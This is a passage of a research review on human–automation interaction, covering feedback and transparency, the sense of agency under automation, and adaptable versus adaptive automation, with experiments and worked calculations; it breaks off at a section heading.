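In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989, published 1990) argues that people lose track of automated work because they get too little feedback, not because there is too much automation. In one of his cases, an airliner leaked fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the plane level by slowly turning the control wheel, and nobody noticed. Then the flight engineer remarked that a fuel tank was emptying although the engines were drawing from a different one. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, saw that the wheel had turned, and discovered the imbalance.

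Norman asks the reader to imagine the same flight with the first officer flying by hand. The captain would still be leaving the flying to someone else, but would be much better informed, because the first officer would probably have said that the plane needed more and more correction and wondered aloud why.

Another of his cases involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer warned him that they were too low and got no answer, but wasn't alarmed because this captain rarely answered. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. So people can fall out of the loop because a colleague is silent. Automation may still add danger of its own, especially if machines are silent more often than colleagues are.

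The pilots in the fuel leak had already seen the wheel move, which was the information they needed, so more information would not necessarily have helped. Norman thinks alarms are a poor solution because each instrument sounds its own warning at a fixed threshold and the warnings multiply. He wants something more like the informal talk of a good crew, but admits that nobody yet knew how to design it.

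His other recommendation is to make automation either less intelligent or more so. He thinks the worst machine is one that can take over ordinary work but cannot handle every abnormality or explain what it is doing. Intelligence in this sense is different from the level of automation, but the advice fits poorly with a general preference for moderation. In a later essay, Norman adds that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" because the people supervising it become complacent. This is closer to Bainbridge's argument than to his own about feedback, and someone who has stopped watching may not notice a better display either.

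Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency with licensed crews in three full-scope simulator experiments. Transparency here means that operators can see what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. In the first two experiments, crews performed better with displays that revealed the work of automation on individual components, such as interlocks and controllers. In the third, software took over carrying out procedures and special displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not reappear.

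The first two results support Norman's argument where it is most convincing, on devices that work out of sight. The third is hard for both sides to explain, because it involved procedure automation, which the crews in the 2002 experiment also used. With this kind of automation, a lower level has not measurably helped licensed operators when a fault occurs, and neither has greater transparency. The displays in the third experiment may have been poor, or following an agent through a long procedure may take more attention than checking a controller.

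Research outside nuclear plants is inconclusive. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of the leading model of transparency, most of them with military decision aids. Performance improved as the model predicted in some tests but not in others, and effects on awareness were small or absent. Designers had also applied the model inconsistently, so a test may have failed because of a poor display as much as a flawed principle.

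The review also notes that engineers in other fields call a technology "transparent" when it works so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it, which is almost the opposite meaning. Boeing chose this kind of transparency for the software involved in the 737 MAX accidents.

Designers can both limit automation and improve feedback. NASA combines the two approaches in a set of slides, according to which more automation makes failures worse and transparency can reduce the damage. If that is right, the useful question is how much of the damage a good display removes.

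### An experiment that could separate the two views

To test whether design matters more than the level of automation, experimenters would have to vary the level and the quality of the display independently. Licensed crews could run a realistic procedure with software that either recommends each step or carries it out. At each level, half the crews would have an ordinary display and half would have one that shows what the software is doing and why. After a long period of normal operation, the software would fail without warning. It would sometimes stop, sometimes recommend or take a wrong step, and sometimes hide a faulty component, because people may handle these failures differently.

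The experimenters would measure the crew's speed and errors during routine work, how long the crew took to notice the failure, and how well it responded. To test awareness, they would ask the crew about the current state of the plant, such as whether a particular valve was open.

If the level matters most, crews whose software carries out the steps should cope worse with failure whichever display they have, but if feedback matters most, this should happen only with the ordinary display. A good display might instead remove only part of the disadvantage, which would support the combined view.

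The obstacle is the number of crews needed, because a failure is a complete surprise only once and each crew can therefore provide only one such result. Suppose the higher level worsens the response by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, with the ordinary display and not at all with the better one. The experiment would need about 49 crews in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the display makes this difference, at the usual 5 percent threshold. That comes to nearly 200 crews for a single type of failure, compared with eight in the 2002 experiment.

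Testing operators one at a time would make large numbers more practical but would leave out teamwork. Skraaning describes a Halden programme, planned to run to 2026, in which single operators face systemic failures in a simulator of a small modular reactor. Its aims are to find out how such failures affect performance and to test ways of helping operators deal with them. It is not designed to compare levels of automation, so it may show that a better display helps without showing whether a lower level would have helped more.

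## Whether people feel less in control as automation rises

As the Halden crews' ratings suggest, people can feel less in control without performing measurably worse, so psychologists measure the feeling separately.

The obvious method is to ask people whether they feel in control, although "Did you do that?" is a strange question to put to someone who has just pressed a switch, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. The answers can also be misleading. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel the same in all of them. An experimenter who presents four levels of automation may therefore get four different ratings whatever the participants feel.

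### Judging time instead

Many researchers measure the sense of agency indirectly, using a measure called intentional binding. People judge the time between their own voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it is, and shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement. Researchers therefore treat a longer judged gap as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

In the original method, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and reports where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. Each event first happens alone, which gives a baseline. Then the key press causes the tone 250 milliseconds later. If the participant now reports the press as happening 15 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the gap seems 60 milliseconds shorter, at 190 milliseconds. In a simpler version, participants estimate the length of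 the gap directly, which suits more complicated tasks but doesn't show which event's perceived time shifted.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the simpler version in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants worked at the French aerospace lab but were not pilots. They watched an aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way, which the system marked with a red circle. The aircraft then needed a new heading. There were four levels of automation:

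| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, the participants learned from a message whether the conflict was resolved, and they estimated the delay. They did this nine times at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

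Judged delay rose and rated causation fell with each step up in automation. Within individual participants, the two measures had a mean correlation of −0.84. However, each correlation comes from only four points, and two measures that both change steadily from one level to the next will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

At full automation, participants pressed no key. They judged the time from a green light and a sound to the message, and timing different events could in itself have changed their estimates. The other three levels make a better comparison. Participants pressed the same button at the same point in all three, but what they had done beforehand affected how long the delay after the press seemed. They judged it to be longer if the computer had chosen the heading, and longer still if the computer had also entered the heading.

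At the shortest delay, however, the level of automation made no significant difference. This is odd, because binding in the original experiments was strong at a quarter of a second and weaker at longer gaps. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the time window for binding depends on the task, but they did not test this.

### Effort and prompts

Choosing and entering a heading takes effort, so participants' workload might explain their estimates. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, varied workload and automation separately in an online experiment with 180 people. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, a second pressed it when the computer prompted them, and a third watched the computer trigger the event. A tone followed 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and participants reproduced the gap by pressing the space bar twice. Meanwhile, they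 had to remember either two or eight letters.

On average, people underestimated the gap by 29 milliseconds if they chose when to act. They overestimated it by 31 milliseconds if they acted after a prompt, and by 84 milliseconds if the computer acted. Automation therefore weakened binding even though the task involved almost no decisions.

Workload mattered only after a prompt, when the average error was 2 milliseconds with two letters to remember and 61 milliseconds with eight. In a companion experiment with shorter delays, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) found in *Human-machine sense of agency* that binding was greatest with less automation and less workload. So if mental effort has an effect, it seems to lengthen the judged gap. In the flight simulator, participants gave their shortest estimates when they had the most to do, so effort is unlikely to explain those estimates.

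Zanatto and colleagues also recommend that machines give instructions about two seconds before a person has to act. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they varied the time between the key press and the tone, not between the prompt and the key press.

### When help does not weaken the feeling

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a different pattern. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage. At 90 percent automation, a joystick position that would have put the cursor 100 pixels off centre put it only 10 pixels off. At 100 percent, the joystick did not affect the cursor's position.

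Ueda and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 people in each and did not tell them that automation was helping. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had felt and how well they thought they had done. Compared with manual control, felt control was higher at 33 percent automation, not significantly different at 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent, and lower at 95 and 100 percent. Only the 33 percent level produced a clear gain, though Ueda and colleagues describe automation as enhancing the sense of agency until it exceeds 90 percent. Participants' ratings of their own performance stayed well above the manual level even at full automation.

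This result and Berberian's can both be right, because the automation took over different things. In the flight simulator, the computer took over decisions, and someone who presses a button to engage a heading they did not choose has contributed little. In the tracking task, participants had the same aim at every level and kept moving the joystick throughout, while the computer helped them achieve that aim.

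According to the comparator model, a leading theory, people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they predicted. Succeeding at the task also seems to contribute to this feeling. With a little automation, the cursor stays closer to the target and its mismatch with the hand is hard to notice, so people credit themselves. At 95 percent automation, the cursor stays on target even when the hand has plainly missed, which makes the mismatch easy to notice.

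The two teams also asked different questions, one about causing a manoeuvre and the other about controlling a cursor. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a 2026 paper, argues that research has focused on movements and their outcomes and neglected decisions. A person could truthfully report strong control over a cursor even if a machine decided where it should go.

Ueda's participants might have felt differently had they known about the help, but people who know about such help can still feel more in control. Wen and colleagues describe a difficult game, with a delay between command and response, in which a computer ignored players' mistaken commands. This made players feel more in control, and another group later found the same effect in people who knew that the computer was helping.

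A continuous task isn't enough to preserve the feeling, though. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The system combined the person's command with its own:

executed command = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command

This formula set only the direction of movement, and the joystick normally set the speed. The person steered at *α* = 0, while at *α* = 1 the arm headed straight for the object as long as the person kept using the joystick. As *α* rose, the arm's path became shorter, but participants felt less in control.

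The type of assistance may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues describe a remotely operated construction machine whose operators felt about as much in control as under manual operation when the system blended an ideal path with their own, but much less in control when it steered towards a goal. Collier's robot arm also steered towards a goal, and participants could see it move in a direction they had not commanded. The larger the angle between the commanded and actual directions, the less in control they felt. They had also just learned how the assistance worked and had to compare different amounts of it, which would have drawn their attention to any mismatch.

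In one simulator experiment that Wen and colleagues review, drivers felt less in control than in manual driving, even though the system corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. This was probably because they noticed the corrections.

People's sense of control may also depend on who else is involved. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) describes a survey of 21 people about robots for household tasks. Having a third party program or operate the robot reduced their sense of agency more than having the robot act autonomously did. The sample was small and mostly young women with some college education, but the result suggests that users don't always feel more in control when a human operates the robot.

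### Whether binding measures agency

The evidence from people's time judgments depends on the disputed assumption that binding comes from intending an action. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes also produce binding. On this view, people perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time even when no one intended the cause.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues tested this idea in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself. Binding was just as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button. In a follow-up experiment, however, participants reported more agency over their own presses. If both results hold, binding can stay the same while felt control changes.

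Later experiments cast doubt on the first result. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that the random mixture of delays had hidden a difference, because people who are unsure of a duration judge it as closer to the average of recent ones. They grouped equal delays together and tested 26 people. The average judged gap was 271 milliseconds after a participant's own press, 335 after the virtual hand's and 308 when the button moved by itself. People also showed more binding for their own presses when the delays came in random order. A closer repeat of the original experiment also did not reproduce its findings.

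But Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, found that participants judged the gap to be shorter after a movement than after an external signal, with no difference between voluntary and passive movements. They conclude that binding comes from prediction and from combining information from the senses, and doubt its use as a measure of agency.

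A good measure of agency should also agree with what people report. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, asked 78 people to press keys that produced tones. The group showed clear binding, but people with stronger binding did not rate their agency higher. The task was so simple that most of them may have been sure they had caused the tones, in which case their ratings would have varied too little to reveal a link. It is harder to explain why binding weakens as people learn a task, as *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports, since better performance generally goes with a stronger reported sense of agency.

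Two recent meta-analyses suggest that binding is linked to intention, but not only to intention. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025) covers 75 studies and finds stronger binding for more voluntary actions. The perceived time of the outcome also depends on the delay, whether the outcome is good or bad, and which sense detects it. Marika Mariano and Laura Zapparoli analysed 21 studies with more than a thousand participants. They found stronger binding when people chose their actions freely and, in most contexts, when the outcome was good, according to the Bial Foundation's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025).

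A difference in binding is therefore evidence about agency only if these other influences stay the same. In Berberian's experiment, the delays were the same at every level of automation. The outcomes may have differed, since a computer probably resolved more conflicts than novices did. That difference should have strengthened binding as automation rose, but binding weakened. The ratings also support the experiment's main finding, so it would hold even if binding measured only perceived causation.

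### Feeling in control and being in control

People can feel less in control as automation rises, even when they still make the only decision that affects the outcome. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) gave 43 students a game in which a balloon earned more money the larger it grew but earned nothing if it burst. The computer did the pumping at all four levels of automation, which differed only in how the pumping started, from the student pressing any key at any time to the computer starting by itself. At every level, students could stop the pumping whenever they liked, and only this decision affected their earnings. Average felt control fell with each increase in automation, from 5.1 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale.

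In another experiment, 51 students pumped up balloons and got a warning on 20, 50 or 80 percent of them. When warnings were more reliable, students felt slightly more in control (their ratings rose from about 3.5 to 3.9) and put more pumps into the balloons that didn't burst. Chen and Zhang interpret the extra pumping as greater risk-taking, caused partly by the stronger sense of agency. But the warning came at about half the balloon's capacity, so a student who had learned this could estimate when it would burst. Students did not burst significantly more balloons with more reliable warnings, so they seem to have been better informed rather than more reckless. They also rated their control after each balloon, so the feeling of control may have resulted from a large payout instead of causing the extra pumping.

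People can feel more in control when a machine is less reliable. Chen and Zhang cite an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues in which people felt more agency when the automation gave more false alarms, possibly because they had to think harder. An operator's sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how well the whole system is working.

Feeling in control isn't a reliable guide to the operator's own performance. In Ueda's tracking task, people who thought they were doing better generally felt more in control when automation was at 66 percent or below, but the relation was weakly negative from 80 percent upwards. In Collier's experiment, stronger feelings of control went with longer, less efficient paths (a correlation of 0.52). Much of this correlation arose because the assistance both shortened the path and weakened the feeling of control, so it doesn't show that people who feel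 more in control steer worse when given the same amount of help.

People do not always want to feel as much in control as possible. When Collier's participants could set the level of assistance with a dial, they kept it close to full in about 20 percent of trials and turned it off in about 5 percent. In just over half, they kept the dial near the middle, where it started, so those trials are weak evidence of what they preferred.

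The main safety question is whether people who feel in control respond better when automation fails. Wen and colleagues think they do, because people pay more attention to things they can control, and a driver who no longer feels responsible for the car may stop watching the road. They note that drivers brake more slowly when using cruise control, but attribute this mainly to drivers being less ready to move and having to switch tasks, which could happen regardless of how much control the drivers felt. To test the effect of this feeling alone, an experimenter would have to change it without changing what the driver does, and then make the automation fail.

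Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to maintain their sense of agency, and that this may help prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. Their experiment included no automation failures, and its results could equally be a reason for concern. At 90 percent automation, people felt about as much in control as when they did all the steering, although only a tenth of their error appeared on the screen. If the help stopped, a miss of 10 pixels would immediately become a miss of 100, and they would have had no earlier feeling of lost control to alert them. Ueda and colleagues also raise the possibility that practice with an assisted tool overwrites a person's earlier skill, which would make the miss even larger.

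## The case for letting people change the level

One way to keep operators involved is to leave them a small share of the work. Another is adaptable automation, which lets them decide how large that share should be and change it during the task. Its advocates point out that the operator often has information the machine lacks. A blood-pressure pump measures pressure, but the nurse may also know that porters are about to move the patient to a scanner, which could disturb the readings. The nurse can then switch to dosing by hand before the porters arrive. Software could make that switch only if its designers had foreseen the situation.

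Choosing the level may also keep people engaged, since they have to check how a task is going before deciding whether to hand it over. Miller and Parasuraman argue that doing a task directly takes more effort but leaves a person more aware of how it is being done. Someone who controls the level can accept that extra effort when awareness matters most. The machine should also surprise people less often, because those who have just switched levels usually know which mode it is in.

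The remaining argument is that being able to change the level lets the person doing the work, rather than the designer, decide which tasks to automate, and take a task back at any time. Some people would want this authority even if it made the work no faster or safer.

However, people must notice they need help before they can ask for it, and they are least likely to notice when they are busiest. This resembles Bainbridge's point that operators have to take over at the worst moment.

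### Holding the switch in a simulated plant

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared three ways of changing the level of automation in a simulation of a highly automated plant, using software from Manzey's group in Berlin. They divided 36 people into three groups. People in the first group changed the level themselves. In the second group, the machine changed it when certain events occurred, and in the third, the machine changed it in response to the person's performance. After three hours of training, everyone worked through a four-hour session, partly in quiet and partly with noise as a source of stress.

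No arrangement clearly produced the best performance. People who controlled the level managed the system more actively and felt more confident than the other two groups. Workload, fatigue and anxiety were highest when the machine responded to performance.

The more active management supports the argument about engagement, but it did not measurably improve results. With about 12 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, so it does not show that the arrangements were equally good. Still, a manual switch is easier to build than software that decides when to switch, which favours adaptable automation if the two are otherwise equal.

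In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) compared adaptable automation with a fixed, intermediate level. They built a mock chemical plant that psychology students could learn to run quickly. At the fixed level, the software proposed actions, the student chose one and the software carried it out. In the adaptable version, students could delegate any or all of the four main tasks to the software.

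In their first experiment, with 101 students, the researchers found no difference between the two designs. They suspected that constant adjustments had overwhelmed people with so little training. In a second experiment with a revised simulator, adaptable automation did better than the intermediate level while everything was working, but it did not improve situation awareness or the handling of faults.

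One possible reason is that people who are free to stay involved may still delegate all four tasks, which puts them in much the same position as someone supervising full automation. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, cite an experiment by Li and others in which operators who could set the level often chose the highest one and then had little to do.

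### Preferred levels

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments with 154 people in total, who could choose from up to six levels of automation in a simulated workplace. About 95 percent had a clearly preferred level, which they used more than half the time. Most preferred intermediate levels to the highest or lowest. They rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved by a small step.

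In a related experiment with 40 people, most chose a level that relieved them of most tasks but left them the authority to decide. This is close to what Onnasch and colleagues recommend for people who must handle breakdowns. But preferences varied a lot, so any fixed level would have suited some people badly.

That is a good argument for letting people choose a level, but a weaker one for letting them change it during the task. If nearly everyone picks a level and stays with it, they could set it at the start of a shift. Being able to switch later is useful only if the best level for a person changes during the task.

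Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, examined whether these preferences depend on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and move it between tasks. They gave 303 students a questionnaire and asked them how much help they would want from a computer in an imaginary detection task. On average, students with low attentional control wanted the computer to do 67.5 percent of the work, and those with high attentional control wanted it to do 61.5 percent.

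Thirty-six of these students then judged whether lines and tones were short or long, with help from software that was right 90 percent of the time. At the most automated level they could choose, the software's answer stood unless the student vetoed it within three seconds. Students with low attentional control spent 44 percent of their time at this level, compared with 29 percent for the others, but the overall relationship was not statistically significant.

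Both groups spent very little time at one level in the middle of the scale, where the student was mainly responsible for lines on the left of the screen and the software for those on the right. Keeping track of two sets of rules may have been too much trouble. Whether people prefer an intermediate level may therefore depend on how it divides the work.

Thropp and colleagues concluded that the amount of control people want does not necessarily match what they need. In their second experiment, they assigned each of 32 other students to one of two fixed levels. These students generally detected targets better than those in the first experiment.

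The students with a fixed level may have done better simply because they had more help, so the comparison does not show that choice itself did the harm. Half of the students in the second experiment worked at the veto level all the time, while those in the first used it only 30 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the task. The first experiment's averages also include judgements that students made before they received the software's advice.

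In fact, students at the veto level would probably have done better by leaving the software alone. Thropp and colleagues measured detection with *d′*, which is zero for guessing and rises as people tell targets from non-targets more accurately:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Software with 90 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. Students who could veto its decisions averaged a *d′* of 2.27, which suggests that their vetoes did more harm than good.

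### The cost of choosing

The strongest evidence against adaptable automation comes from *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, the manuscript for a paper that Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues published in 2006. Forty students did three tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on cross hairs, turned pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct.

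Only the joystick task could be automated. Half of the students could hand it to the computer for ten seconds whenever they wanted by pressing the space bar. The other students could not choose when this happened. The researchers paired each of them with a student who could, an arrangement known as a yoked design. If a student pressed the bar three minutes into a trial, the partner's joystick task also became automatic for ten seconds at the three-minute mark.

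The analysis covered 36 students, because four could not do the tasks adequately.

| Measure | Chose when to automate | Same schedule, no choice | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in managing fuel | 182.8 | 127.7 | Yes |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 73.5 | 60.5 | Yes |
| Error in joystick task | 33.6 | 27.2 | No |
| Gauge faults detected | 89% | 82% | No |
| Instrument values recalled correctly | 64% | 71% | No |

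Students who chose when to use the automation had 43 percent more error in managing fuel and rated their workload 13 points higher than yoked students, who had the same amount of automation at the same times. Because of this matching, the difference can't be due to the automation itself or to moving in and out of it, as it could have been if the comparison were with students who worked by hand throughout. That leaves the effect of having the choice, which meant watching one's own performance, deciding when to ask for help and pressing the bar.

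The comparison measures the net effect of choosing. Students with the choice could ask for help when they needed it, while their partners got help at times that suited someone else and could not predict the switches. Both differences should have favoured the students who chose. They still managed fuel worse, so the burden of choosing must have outweighed any benefit from better timing, at least on that task.

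Most students automated the joystick task for only about 7 percent of the time, or roughly 19 presses of the bar in 45 minutes. So few presses suggest that the main burden was deciding whether to press. But students also controlled the pumps from the keyboard, and pressing the bar might have interfered with that. A third group that pressed the bar whenever a light came on would separate the effect of deciding from the effect of pressing.

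Part of the drawback may also come from this particular switch. Help lasted only ten seconds, so students who wanted more had to decide again almost at once. They had also practised for only 20 minutes. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a longer period of automation, or one that operators could set themselves, might have worked better. Sauer's participants had three hours of training, and those who controlled the level reported no more workload than those whose level changed with events.

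Bailey and colleagues also found that students who automated more often did worse on the joystick task and reported a higher workload. They think choosing distracted these students. It is at least as likely that the students automated more because they were already struggling. Judging from the degrees of freedom, the researchers also seem to have treated three trials by each of 18 students as 54 independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

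The yoked experiment does not show which system a designer should choose, since nobody would install automation that copies another person's schedule. Other experiments compare a manual switch with more realistic alternatives and find a similar drawback. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. Those who set its speed with buttons reported more autonomy but also greater task demands. Production was fastest when the robot adjusted its speed according to how close the person was. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it shows that people can feel more in control while also putting in more effort.

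Melman and colleagues tested 24 people in a driving simulator whose steering could be more or less sensitive. Either the driver or the car decided when to switch, but drivers did all the steering in both settings, so switching did not change the level of automation. Sensitive steering made bends easier and straight roads harder. On bends, drivers reported more effort when they changed the setting with a button than when the car changed it for them (2.9 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale). Their position in the lane also varied more, over a range of 3.27 metres against 2.81.

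Even so, 13 of the 24 preferred to make the change themselves. Ten ranked the automatic system third or fourth of the four they tried, while only four ranked the manual one that low. A driver who disliked changing settings could leave the manual system in one of them, which may explain why so few objected to it. Whether this freedom is worth a small loss of precision depends on the task, and the loss seems easier to accept in a car that stays in its lane than in a pump that keeps a patient alive.

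### Good judgement or habit

If choosing takes attention, people may be right to switch rarely. Suppose a better level would save an operator *g* points a minute, switching costs *c* points of lost attention, and the new conditions will last *T* minutes. Switching is worthwhile when

*g* × *T* > *c*

If the better level saves 2 points a minute and each switch loses 10, switching helps only when the conditions last more than five minutes. An operator whose workload rises and falls every minute should stay at one level, but one facing an hour of heavy work should switch. Rare switching could therefore reflect either good judgement or habit.

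In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs within limits while also watching gauges and responding to a coloured bar. When the students could decide when to automate the gauges, they seldom did. They automated them no more often when the reservoirs became harder to control, which looks like habit.

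But the students had a reason to reset gauges by hand, because they earned points for their own resets but none for the computer's. They detected only 86 percent of gauge events, compared with 95 percent under one of the arrangements in which the machine started the automation, yet they scored more points (1,714 against 1,367). This advantage disappeared when Montgomery adjusted the scores to credit the computer's resets. Automating the gauges didn't help students control the reservoirs either, so they had little to gain from switching when that task became harder. They may have worked this out, or they may just have left the switch alone.

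Better evidence of judgement comes from experiments in which people changed the level as their needs changed. Thropp's students used the veto level more when they had to judge lines and tones together than when they judged only lines or only tones. In another experiment with the plant simulation, 60 people chose higher levels of automation in noise than in quiet. Melman's drivers switched an average of 5.5 times on a route where the car would have switched three times, and about ten of them changed the steering for the bends before a display advised it. Drivers can see a bend coming, and they benefit from the right steering immediately. A control-room operator may have no clear sign that the best level has changed, and may not get prompt feedback after switching.

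People are less reliable at judging when a mistake would matter. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much an aid explained its advice, rather than how much of the work it did. In their first experiment, 73 students picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice that was right 80 percent of the time. Errors on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus.

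Across two experiments, participants asked for the fuller explanation on 41 percent of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the risk was higher. The researchers had expected people to study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it, and so to make better use of the advice. But participants were no more accurate when they could choose than when the amount of explanation was fixed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that choice itself makes people more engaged, because the fuller explanation did not improve accuracy even when everyone received it.

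Habit could also explain some of the preference for intermediate levels. People often avoid the ends of a scale, whatever the options mean. They may also stay near the starting point, as many of Collier's participants did with the dial that controlled a robot arm. An experimenter could test for the first habit by offering levels 1 to 4 to one group and levels 3 to 6 to another. If people like level 4 because of what it does, they should choose it in both groups, even though it is the top of one range and near the bottom of the other. Starting people at random levels would show whether they move towards the same choice or stay where they began.

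To judge how well people switch levels, researchers need to know which level is best for each person. They could first have each participant work at every level, under light and heavy workloads, and measure their performance. Participants would then choose their own level while the workload changed for either two minutes or half an hour, with a display showing how long each change would last. People using good judgement would ignore most of the short changes and switch during the long ones if another level suited them better, while people acting from habit would stay at their usual level throughout.

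Prompts could help if habit is the problem. In the experiment with 60 people, some could change the level freely, some received a prompt, and others had to choose. Forced choice had a slight advantage, perhaps because it made people reconsider a level they would otherwise have left alone. But each prompt also interrupts the work and adds a decision, which seems to have burdened Bailey's students.

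## The case for letting the machine change the level

If deciding when to switch levels is a burden, a designer can let the machine decide. Advocates of adaptive automation expect this to help people who are too busy to ask for help. It could also help people with too little to do, because a nurse whose mind has wandered on a quiet night is unlikely to notice that it has.

The aim of adaptive automation, according to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, is to keep a person's workload within a "proper" band, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much. An adaptive system should therefore sometimes make the job harder by handing work back. This partly answers the case for limiting automation, because if the machine does most of the work only during the busiest minutes, the person can spend the rest of the shift practising the task and following events.

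Researchers have written about adaptive automation much more often than they have tried it. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues retrieved 2,555 records from ten years of aviation research for a US Army review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024). After they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, 133 remained. Most of these were reviews or design proposals, and only 13 put adaptive automation to use.

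### What makes the machine switch

The simplest trigger for changing the level of automation is an event. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, give the example of a military aircraft that activates all its defences when a certain weapon-delivery sequence begins. Pilots can learn such a rule in advance, so the switch need not surprise them. But designers have to foresee the event, and the rule ignores how the pilot is doing. It therefore takes over work even when the pilot is coping well, and it doesn't help a pilot who is struggling with a problem the designers didn't foresee.

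A machine can instead measure the person's performance. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, software counted how many of four changes on a map a person had noticed, and switched on an aid if the count was below half. This rule adapts to the individual, but only after performance has fallen. Four changes are also very few to judge by. Someone who notices 30 percent of changes in the long run has a 35 percent chance of catching at least two of the four and getting no help. Someone who notices 60 percent has an 18 percent chance of catching fewer than two and getting help anyway. Counting over more changes would reduce these errors but delay the help.

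In many jobs there is also little to count, because people can think hard while doing almost nothing that a computer can record. Bailey and colleagues give this as a reason to use bodily signals. They recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from four places on the scalp and calculated an engagement index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The three terms are the shares of the signal's power in different frequency bands. Beta waves, the fastest of the three, are more prominent in alert people, while alpha and theta waves are more prominent in relaxed or drowsy ones. If beta makes up 20 percent of the power and alpha and theta together make up 50 percent, the index is 8. The software compared the index with the student's average during practice. The computer took over a joystick task when the index rose above this baseline and returned the task to the student when the index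 fell below it.

The index covered the previous 20 seconds and the software updated it every two seconds, so a sudden emergency might take several updates to show. The index also measures how alert someone is, but not what they are attending to. A student absorbed in a private worry could look fully engaged, and the computer could then take over the joystick.

In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues propose that a human should remain the driver, with the computer taking control only if an eye tracker, which shows where the driver is looking, detects distraction. They wanted a system that drivers would seldom complain gave false alarms, which is difficult because dangerous distraction is rare. Suppose a driver is dangerously distracted during 2 percent of the software's checks. If the software detects 90 percent of those cases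 but mistakes 5 percent of the others for distraction, then 1,000 checks will produce 18 correct detections and 49 false alarms.

A machine that changes the level of automation on a timetable needs no sensors. If designers expect people's attention to fade after half an hour, they can have the machine return a task to the person for ten minutes at that point. The person can know exactly when to expect it. But people tire at different rates, and the task may come back when the person is busiest.

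Designers can also combine triggers. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) describes systems that switch only if performance drops and workload appears high. Requiring both signs prevents many needless switches but leaves more people without help they need. For example, if each sign appears in 80 percent of overloaded people and 10 percent of others, and the signs are independent within each group, both appear in 64 percent of overloaded people and 1 percent of others.

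### Giving a task back for a while

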